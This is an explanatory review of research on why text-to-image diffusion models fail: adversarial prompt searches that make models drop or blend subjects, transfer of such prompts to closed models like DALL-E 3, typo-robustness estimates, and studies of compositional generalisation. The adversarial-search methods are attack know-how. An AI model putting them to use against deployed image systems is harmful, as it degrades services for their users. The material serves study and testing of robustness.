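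Their explanation is that some subjects take shape sooner than others. For 1,000 subjects, they compared the unfinished picture at every step with the final version and found that some outlines settled much earlier than others. A subject that forms quickly may take up the space before a slower one has an outline.

Other pictures blended two subjects. The prompt "A silver salmon and a feather" produced a feather shaped like a salmon. To test whether the subjects' similar outlines caused this, Du and colleagues began with a prompt for the salmon and switched to "a photo of a feather" after the first few steps. The result closely resembled the blend. When they switched to a magician, no magician appeared, presumably because one doesn't fit within a fish's outline. The early steps fix the shape, which is also why it is hard for a model to draw a hairless sheep.

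A third group of pictures showed another meaning of the subject's name. Adding "and a ball" to "a photo of a bat" turned the animal into sports equipment, and adding "a traitor" to a prompt for a warthog produced a military vehicle. Finally, the position of the changed word seemed to matter. In a long description of clogs, replacing "footwear" with "pistol" near the beginning produced a pistol, but replacing "Dutch" near the end still produced clogs.

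### Are the failures real?

Not all of these outputs are mistakes. A baseball bat is a sensible reading of "a bat and a ball". The altered description of clogs begins with "A type of pistol", so a model that draws a pistol is roughly following the prompt. The contrast with "Dutch" may therefore have little to do with position. The salmon image is a mistake, because the prompt asked for a fish and a feather and the picture contained neither a proper fish nor a separate feather.

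The two penalties in the search are meant to keep the prompt's meaning from changing. Without them, the success rate on long prompts was 91.3%, but the average similarity to the original prompt was 0.37. With both, the success rate fell by ten percentage points and similarity rose to 0.84. Most of the attacks therefore don't depend on turning the prompt into gibberish. But a similarity score can't guarantee that two prompts mean the same thing, so a person has to read the altered prompt and decide what it describes.

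The classifier has to choose one label out of 1,000, so if a prompt asks for two things and the model draws both correctly, the picture still counts as a failure when the classifier labels the added one. The search program was also rewarded for making this same classifier give the wrong answer, so it may have found pictures that confuse the classifier but not people.

In *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023) found that when a search relied on ordinary image classifiers, most of the apparent failures were the classifiers' errors. They therefore combined several recognition models, including one trained only on outlines, which is less easily misled by changes in style. People who checked the new results judged more than 80% of the failures to be genuine, so up to a fifth were still false.

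Newer judges still need such checks. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that vision-language models used as judges are highly vulnerable to attacks that inflate their scores. A search for failures would exploit the same kind of weakness to lower scores instead. The best safeguard is to have the failures confirmed by people, or at least by a judge that wasn't used in the search.

Liu and colleagues restricted their search to readable sentences to answer another common objection, that nobody would type the prompts. A language model suggests words that could come next. The program then calculates which vector would do the most damage and adds the suggested word whose vector is closest to that one. It repeats this up to ten times. For one prompt it found, "A photo of a cat tracking bears", the cat was missing from 96% of the images. The images used random starting noise, so an unlucky seed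 can't be the reason. The scene is odd, but the sentence is short, grammatical and easy to understand. Gao and colleagues instead limited their search to errors that people really make.

Liu and colleagues also kept the prompt fixed and searched for starting noise that made the model fail. For "A photo of a cat", they found some noise that always gave distorted pictures and some that gave natural-looking scenes without a cat. A search that can choose the starting noise can make even a simple prompt look difficult, so a failing prompt needs retesting with fresh noise.

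A bizarre prompt can be informative if it exposes a mechanism that also affects ordinary prompts. For example, people ask for two animals in one picture, and Du and colleagues show a model blending a zebra and a giraffe. But the success rate of a search doesn't measure how often users will run into the problem.

### Trying the prompts on other models

Gradients require access to the model's parameters, which companies rarely provide. Researchers can instead find failing prompts on an open model and try them on a closed one. Du and colleagues reported that some of their prompts also affected DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. (Other researchers look for prompts that evade content filters, which is a separate subject.)

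Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MMDT*, measured this transfer on a larger scale. They began with prompts for an object, an attribute such as a colour, or a spatial relation. In the main attacks, a program added a string of tokens to the end of a prompt and adjusted the string to move the encoder's vector towards a different target, such as another colour. For objects, they also used typos. They kept 2,848 altered prompts that succeeded against at least one of three open models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenDalle.

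The table shows the accuracy of four other models on the original prompts and then on the altered ones:

| Model | Objects | Attributes | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 80.8% → 77.0% | 94.2% → 55.7% | 31.8% → 26.0% |
| DALL-E 3 | 90.0% → 85.0% | 98.8% → 58.6% | 65.3% → 51.2% |
| Dreamlike | 86.0% → 75.4% | 98.0% → 63.0% | 31.1% → 26.7% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 92.6% → 81.5% | 97.6% → 61.5% | 33.8% → 20.6% |

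Every altered prompt had made the model it was written for fail. On DALL-E 3, the altered object prompts had little effect, with 15% failing compared with 10% of the originals. The altered attribute prompts transferred much better, raising the failure rate from about 1% to 41%. DALL-E 3's overall accuracy fell from 80.8% to 61.4%, but this figure doesn't show the difference between object and attribute prompts. Accuracy on spatial relations had less room to fall, because three of the four models got only about a third of them right with the original prompts.

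Xu and colleagues' results don't establish why attributes are so vulnerable. The added tokens might suggest the target colour, in which case a model that uses it is partly following the prompt. Extra tokens of any kind might also weaken the link between an adjective and its noun, and testing random tokens of the same length would show how large that effect is. The grading also differed, with a detector checking for objects and a vision-language model, LLaVA-1.6, answering questions about attributes. DALL-E 3 normally works from rewritten prompts, so its scores probably also depend on how the rewriter handled the strange endings.

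*RT2I-Bench*, a more recent benchmark (Glentis, Tsaknakis and colleagues, 2026), compares attacks by how often they succeed, how well they transfer and how inconspicuous they are. The most effective attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time on most of the models tested. The benchmark also provides 1,439 prompts that work on a wide range of systems, producing either a picture that doesn't match the prompt or a picture of something the attacker chose.

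The 60% describes the strongest attacks, so a typical one does worse. Because the 1,439 prompts were selected for strength, they can't show what share of all failing prompts would transfer. They do show that different systems share some weaknesses, and developers can use them to test a new model without running a search that takes a lot of compute.

### The probability that a small change does harm

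A user who makes an occasional typo is less interested in the worst possible one than in the chance that an ordinary one will spoil the picture. Zhang, Tang and colleagues, in *ProTIP* (2024), developed a way to estimate this chance for a given prompt. They call the chance that a random small change does no harm the model's probabilistic robustness:

probabilistic robustness = sum of (probability of each altered prompt × *h*)

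Here *h* is 1 if the altered prompt gives the same distribution of images as the original, and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a prompt has only three possible typos, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the last one changes the images. The robustness is then 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

A real prompt has too many possible typos to test them all, so the program samples them. It inserts, deletes, substitutes or swaps letters, or imitates keyboard slips, in 10% or 20% of the words. One example is "A white daog plays with a red ball on the green grass". The program discards altered prompts whose CLIP vectors are too far from the original's, to exclude changes of meaning.

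An unlucky random seed can produce a bad image from any prompt, so the next step compares sets of images. The program generates one set from the original prompt and another from the prompt with the typo, then calculates every image's CLIPScore against the original prompt. It counts the typo as harmful if a statistical test shows that the second set's scores are lower than chance variation would explain.

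Generating so many images takes a lot of compute, so the program runs the test in up to five stages and stops as soon as the answer is clear. For one prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.5, it tried 400 typos and found 347 harmless, 246 of them at the first stage. The estimated robustness is 347/400, or 86.8%.

Another 400 typos would give a slightly different figure, so Zhang and colleagues subtract a margin of error:

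margin = √[(0.6 × log(log₁.₁ *n* + 1) + log(24/σ) / 1.8) / *n*]

The number of typos is *n*, and σ is the accepted risk that the guarantee is wrong. With *n* = 400, σ = 0.05 and natural logarithms, the margin is 12.2 percentage points, so the robustness is at least 74.6% with 95% confidence. A standard formula for a sample size fixed in advance would give a margin of 6.8 points. The wider margin lets testers check the results after every typo and stop as soon as they are good enough, which would invalidate the standard formula.

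The reported results don't match this formula. Zhang and colleagues set a target of 80% robustness and say that one prompt met it after 70 to 100 typos. The formula requires at least 146 typos at 95% confidence, even if all of them are harmless, and at least 100 at any confidence level. Base-10 logarithms might explain the shorter runs, but they would make the guarantee weaker than the study states. The estimated percentages don't depend on the margin.

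The test is also narrower than the definition. It detects only a fall in CLIPScore, so it could miss a typo that made a cat and a mouse swap roles. At the usual 5% significance level, it would also flag about 20 of 400 harmless typos as harmful by chance. The filter for changes of meaning uses CLIP's text encoder, which is also the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The typos that confuse this encoder most are likely to do the most damage, but the filter is also most likely to discard them, which would make the model look more robust than it is.

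In tests of 36 prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, when 10% of the words were altered, an average of 103 of the 400 typos had been classified as harmful before the final stage. When 20% were altered, the average was 163. Roughly a quarter of random typos at the lower rate measurably reduced the image's match with the prompt, though not necessarily enough for a person to call the picture wrong.

At that rate, a search that tries ten typos has a 95% chance of finding a harmful one. Such a search could make nearly every prompt look breakable, even though a user's single typo would do no harm about three times out of four.

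Zhang and colleagues also used their method to compare three programs that correct the prompt before the image model receives it. All three could improve robustness, and a simple spelling corrector called Autocorrect did best overall. A spelling corrector would not help with "a cat tracking bears", which has no spelling mistakes.

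## What controlled experiments show about generalisation

Many unusual prompts describe combinations that seem unlikely to have appeared in the training data. Most commercial models are trained on secret data, so nobody outside the company can confirm this. A good picture could mean that the model combined familiar things in a new way, or only that it trained on a similar picture.

Guesses about what a model's training data contains are unreliable. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) gives a cat eating sushi with chopsticks as an example of a scene that was probably missing from models' training data. Bradley then searched the captions in a known collection of 50 million Flickr images used to train one model, and found one that described a mural of a cat eating sushi.

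### Searching the training text

Khan, Chen and Song (2026), in *Draw and Tell*, carried out a more systematic search. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.2 klein to write a description of each picture while drawing it, then tested the models on GenEval and on DPG-Bench, a benchmark of long prompts. To find out whether the fine-tuning data contained the benchmarks' prompts, they searched all 549,448 texts attached to the 114,724 training images in five ways:

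- **Exact match.** No text was identical to a prompt from either benchmark.
- **Containment.** Fifteen of GenEval's 553 prompts, such as "a photo of a dog", occurred inside a longer text. None of DPG-Bench's 1,065 did.
- **Shared word sequences.** No DPG-Bench prompt had 13 consecutive words in common with a training text. On average, 0.2% of a prompt's eight-word sequences appeared somewhere in the collection, and the highest share was 7%.
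- **Shared phrases.** For a prompt about a red umbrella and a green cow, the program looked for a text containing both "red umbrella" and "green cow". It found no match for any of the 100 prompts of this kind, or for any of the 100 about positions.
- **Nearest neighbour.** The program found the training text most similar to each prompt by the words they shared, counting rare words more heavily. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median similarity was 0.59 for GenEval and 0.31 for DPG-Bench. The closest text to "a photo of a fire hydrant" was "cartoon fire hydrant in bold red".

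All five tests compare words, so they can miss a paraphrase. "A scarlet parasol beside an emerald cow" describes almost the same scene as the umbrella prompt, but shares little with it except "cow". The tests also miss anything that a picture shows but its text leaves out. A training picture of a red umbrella next to a green cow could help a model whatever the caption mentioned. This weakens Khan and colleagues' argument that overlap could enter only through the prompts because the benchmarks have no reference images.

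A larger limitation is that the search covered only the fine-tuning data. Both models had already trained on other collections, which may have contained any of these scenes, so the search can't show that the benchmark prompts were new to the models. It does show that the fine-tuning data didn't supply them, which is enough for the study's purpose of comparing its method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same images.

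Bradley searched the captions of the model's whole Flickr training collection by keyword and found none about a cow jumping over a candlestick. Two captions contained both "cow" and "candlestick" for other reasons, including one for a page of crests from an old book. The model still drew some plausible pictures of the scene. Bradley describes the combination as "definitely absent" from the training set, which a keyword search of captions can't establish. In the study's appendix, Bradley more cautiously calls the evidence preliminary.

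### Asking for more objects than training contained

Researchers can avoid the problem by generating the training data themselves. Bradley used CLEVR, a program that renders scenes of simple coloured solids, to make 500,000 pictures for each number of objects. Bradley then trained models on scenes with only a few objects and tested them on generating scenes with more.

The prompts were not sentences. Each model received the positions where objects should go, and the models differed only in the form of this input:

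- **Full grid.** A 16-by-16 grid laid over the picture marks the position of every object.
- **Partial grid.** The grid marks one randomly chosen object, even when the scene contains several.
- **List.** The coordinates of every object go into randomly chosen slots in a list of ten.

A classifier counted the objects in 1,024 images for each number of positions. A model passed if at least half of its images contained the requested number of objects or more, and at least 90% were no more than two short. The table shows the highest number each model reached:

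| Objects in training scenes | Full grid | Partial grid | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1–3 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 1–5 | 10 | 3 | 6 |

The full-grid model trained on up to three objects drew exactly seven in 79% of images when the grid marked seven positions. The list model's result of 6 is too high, because only 40% of its images contained six or more objects in the published counts, which is below Bradley's own threshold.

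No model trained only on single-object scenes learned to draw two objects (top row). Those scenes fit the rules "draw an object at every marked position" and "draw one object" equally well. Adding two-object scenes to the training data raised the full-grid model's limit from one object to five.

### What the successful models had in common

Bradley's explanation is about the score, which describes how each pixel of a noisy picture should change to make the picture more likely. The network's estimate of the clean picture contains the same information. In a *local conditional score*, the change at a pixel depends on only a few other pixels, usually nearby ones, and only on the instructions relevant to that part of the picture.

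This pattern arises when the parts of a picture are independent:

p(picture | instructions) = p × p(region 1 | instruction 1) × p(region 2 | instruction 2) × …

The score is the derivative of the logarithm of this probability with respect to each pixel. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a pixel in region 1 appears in only one term of that sum, so the derivative with respect to that pixel depends only on region 1 and instruction 1. Bradley also proves that if the score has this pattern, the parts of the picture are independent.

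A network with local conditional scores can draw scenes of seven objects after training on scenes of three. It can do this because it works on one neighbourhood of the image at a time, and each neighbourhood resembles many in the training pictures even though the whole scene is new.

To see whether the models worked like this, Bradley removed one position at a time from the input and measured how much the estimate changed at each object:

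locality = effects of positions on their own objects / effects of all positions on all objects

If an object's own position accounts for a change of 0.8 and the other positions together account for 0.2, its locality is 0.8. In the early, noisy steps, each part of the full-grid model's picture depended mainly on its own position. In the partial-grid and list models, parts of the picture often depended on distant positions or on none. Late in generation, the pictures from all three models depended on nearby pixels and very little on the positions. Across several models at different stages of training, those with higher locality could add more objects.

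To test whether locality causes this success or only correlates with it, Bradley rebuilt the partial-grid model to enforce locality. The new version processes the picture in overlapping patches of 40 by 40 pixels. For each patch, it receives only the positions inside the patch and the patch's location, and it keeps only the central 8 by 8 pixels of the result. With the same training scenes of one to three objects, the limit rose from two objects to nine. A version trained on single objects reached five, though some of them merged. When Bradley enlarged the patches to cover the whole picture, the model failed again, which suggests that the restriction to local patches caused the improvement.

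The same change raised the list model's reported limit from three to nine, but only 43% of its images contained nine or more objects, and the objects weren't always in the right places. When given nine positions, the rebuilt partial-grid model drew ten objects in 31% of its images.

The experiment shows that locality can produce this kind of generalisation in scenes of nearly independent objects. It is weaker evidence about why ordinary models succeed, because the patches prevented the network from learning a rule about the total number of objects.

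### When new combinations fail

A more pessimistic study followed in 2026. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, argue that standard diffusion models often can't produce new combinations, whatever is done at generation time. Suppose a model has learned what rooms look like in general, what rooms with a couch look like and what rooms with a painting look like. If the two objects have separate effects on the room, the distribution of rooms with both is proportional to:

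p(room with a couch) × p(room with a painting) / p(room)

For scores, multiplication becomes addition and division becomes subtraction:

combined score = couch score + painting score − room score

Classifier-free guidance combines estimates in a similar way. The method has two sources of error. First, the formula is exact for finished pictures but usually only approximate for noisy ones, because adding noise to a combined distribution isn't the same as combining noisy distributions. Feynman-Kac correction reduces this error by generating several candidates at once, calculating at each step how much error the approximation has introduced in each, and replacing poor candidates with copies of better ones.

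The second error is in the learned scores. A network estimates them well for pictures like those in its training data. If few of those pictures contained both a couch and a painting, the formula adds and subtracts estimates where they are least reliable.

Soiffer and colleagues separated the two errors using points on a plane, for which they could calculate the exact scores. In one test, the ordinary points had a variance of 1 both horizontally and vertically. One condition raised the horizontal variance to 10 and the other raised the vertical variance to 10, so combining them should have raised both to 10. About one in ten points in this target distribution lies at least 3.2 units from the centre both horizontally and vertically, compared with about one in 2,000 in the training data for either condition.

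The table shows the distance between the generated points and the correct distribution, where lower is better. The learned scores come from 10,000 training points, and the correction uses 256 candidates.

| Effects of the conditions | Target in training data | Learned | Learned, corrected | Exact | Exact, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Common | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Interacting | Common | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
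| Independent | Rare | 0.39 | 2.82 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Interacting | Rare | 0.85 | 2.83 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

The correction works or does no harm with exact scores, but it makes the result three to seven times worse with learned scores and a rare target. It selects candidates by comparing their scores, so it can favour those with the largest errors when the scores are wrong. When the effects are independent, there is nothing to correct, so any preference is due to error.

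An experiment with pictures of rooms gave a similar pattern. The correction helped the model draw a couch together with a painting or a coffee table when rooms with both objects were common in the training data. When such rooms were rare, a couch and a painting sometimes appeared together, but a couch and a coffee table never did, and the pictures were badly warped. Couches and paintings occupy different parts of a room, whereas couches and coffee tables both take up floor space. These results are sample images without success rates, so they illustrate the argument but don't show how often the correction works.

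The claim that no technique at generation time can solve the problem is a conjecture, because the experiments tested only the simple formula and one correction. The word "catastrophic" describes the corrected results better than the uncorrected ones. Without correction, the distance in the independent, rare case fell from 0.97 with 100 training points to 0.56 with 1,000 and 0.39 with 10,000, so more data helped.

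### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies mostly cover different conditions. Bradley's training scenes showed one, two and three objects together in many arrangements, and the models had to extend that pattern. Soiffer and colleagues tested combinations that were rare in training. When Bradley trained standard models only on single objects, they also failed to draw two.

Bradley's patch-based model doesn't contradict the conjecture either. Soiffer and colleagues limit their claim to models with no special design or training for new combinations, and they recommend such changes. Locality also offers a way to avoid the problem they describe. A room with a couch and a painting may be rare, but the training data still covers the patch of wall with the painting and the patch of floor with the couch, so a network that estimated each patch separately wouldn't have to work outside that data.

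The full-grid model is the best evidence against a broad reading of the pessimistic view. It was a standard network with standard training, yet it generalised from three objects to seven. Standard models can therefore recombine what they have learned when the training scenes are varied enough and the input makes the structure easy to learn. Neither study shows how often real captions meet those conditions.

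### Recovering concepts from an example

In *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried to generate combinations the model had not seen in training by giving it an example image. One of their datasets has handwritten digits in 10 shapes, 4 digit colours and 4 background colours. They trained on 120 of the 160 possible combinations and held out the other 40.

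Suppose the example is a green seven on a navy background, a combination that no training picture had. The method adds noise to the example, then uses the model's scores to move to a nearby peak, a picture to which the model assigns a higher probability than to similar pictures. Repeating this at several noise levels gives a set of typical pictures, some of which may share the example's digit and others its colours. The method selects a few that together match every part of the example and combines them pixel by pixel, giving the most weight to the pictures that match best at each pixel. It then steers generation towards the result. An optional last step fine-tunes a small add-on to the model on 256 of the generated pictures.

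Wang and colleagues tested for more than copying by comparing the output with other pictures of the same held-out combination. They used an F1 score, which is high only if the generated pictures both look like the real ones and cover their variety.

| Method | Coloured digits | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest combination from training | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| Small variations on the example | 0.0% | 20.2% |
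| Recovered concepts | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Recovered concepts with fine-tuning | 76.3% | 24.7% |

The method works well on digits, but on faces it needs fine-tuning to beat small variations on the example. By another measure of similarity to real pictures, the version without fine-tuning was the best of the four on faces, and the fine-tuned version was worse than the small variations. The method's advantage on faces is therefore modest.

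The study shows that a model can contain the parts of a combination it never trained on. But the method receives an image of that combination, so the results don't show that a text prompt could produce it. Nor do they refute Soiffer and colleagues' conjecture, which concerns models that receive no such image.

### More complex prompts, and simpler ones

A prompt can also differ from the training captions in how much detail it gives. *The Intricate Dance of Prompt Complexity, Quality, Diversity, and Consistency* (Zhang, Courville and colleagues, 2026) begins with a toy dataset of four clusters of points, which represent white dogs, black dogs, white cats and black cats. One model was trained on specific prompts such as "black dog" and tested on "cat". Another was trained on general prompts such as "black" and "dog" and tested on "black dog".

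Generalising from specific prompts to general ones proved harder than the reverse. A model that has learned "black" and "dog" can combine them by adding their effects, much as in the couch and painting formula. That works here because the training data contained plenty of black dogs, even though no prompt described them that way. To respond to "cat", a model trained on specific prompts has to mix white cats and black cats in the right proportions. The mixing formula requires the likelihood of a noisy picture under each specific prompt, which diffusion models don't learn. The model tended to average the two clusters instead and produced points between them, where there was almost no training data. Guidance made this much worse, raising the mismatch with the correct distribution from 1.2 without guidance to 23.8 at a weight of 3.

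Developers increasingly train on long, machine-written captions, so one-word prompts may now be more unusual than long ones. The toy result suggests that they could produce less varied pictures than they should, though it doesn't measure how large the effect is in real systems.

Zhang and colleagues then tested real models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1 Schnell. They wrote captions at several levels of detail for the same collections of photographs and matched each caption with at least 20 real images, so that they could compare the variety of generated and real images. More complex prompts made the generated images less diverse and less consistent with the prompt, but brought them closer to the distribution of real photographs. Diversity levelled off when captions were very long.

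More detailed prompts should produce somewhat less diverse pictures, because fewer pictures fit the description. Consistency also falls partly because there are more requirements to meet. If a model meets each requirement independently 95% of the time, it will meet two together about 90% of the time and ten only about 60% of the time. The decline therefore doesn't by itself show that the model handles each requirement less well when prompts are complex.

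Other studies agree about diversity but not about consistency. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025), whose experiments include Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image, found that diversity fell markedly as prompts became more complex, while images continued to match their prompts. *DetailMaster* (2025) tested 12 models on prompts averaging 285 tokens and found that performance dropped significantly. Prompt length may explain part of the disagreement. For example, Stable Diffusion 1.5's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, so models like it can't follow the end of a much longer prompt.

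Prompt rewriting can restore variety. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model expand each short caption into many different ones, the generated pictures were more diverse than the real photographs and scored higher for aesthetics. But more of the generated pictures fell outside the range of the real photographs, so the extra variety was not always realistic.

### From toy scenes to commercial models

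Experiments on toy scenes can suggest why a large model fails, but they can't predict how often, partly because the inputs differ. Bradley's full-grid model received every position directly, while a commercial model has to infer from a sentence which words apply to which part of the picture.

Bradley tested Stable Diffusion XL for locality with a prompt for a horse with a dog to its left and a cat to its right. Each word had nearly the same influence at different places in the picture, and the model rarely put all three animals in the right positions. This fits the theory, but many instructions, such as "watercolour", can't be local because they apply to every pixel.

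For such prompts, Bradley suggests that the separation may exist in the network's internal features rather than in the picture. If so, "watercolour" and "cat" should change those features in directions at right angles to each other, with a similarity of 0. In Stable Diffusion XL, the average similarity was 0.27 to 0.33 between categories such as animals and art styles, and 0.41 to 0.47 within them, so the categories are partly separate but far from independent. Similarity within categories was 1.4 to 1.6 times the similarity between them for the features, and 1.42 times for the pixels, so the features separate the categories only slightly better than the pixels do. Bradley presents these results as only suggestive.

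The negative results don't transfer directly either. Results from a network trained on 10,000 points are weak evidence about one trained on hundreds of millions of pictures, in which couches and coffee tables appear together all the time. Soiffer and colleagues also suggest that latent diffusion models, which include Stable Diffusion and work on a compressed version of the picture, might do better. The 2025 models in CF-World drew rare pairs of things fairly well when the prompt described them plainly, although nobody can show that those pairs were missing from their training data.

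The toy experiments give predictions that researchers could test on large models. New combinations should be easier to generate when their elements occupy separate parts of the picture than when they overlap or change each other's shape. A model should also do better if its training pictures showed each element with a variety of others. A direct test would remove chosen combinations from the pictures and captions of a large collection, then compare a model trained on the reduced collection with one trained on all of it. This would require training a large model twice, which few groups outside industry can afford.
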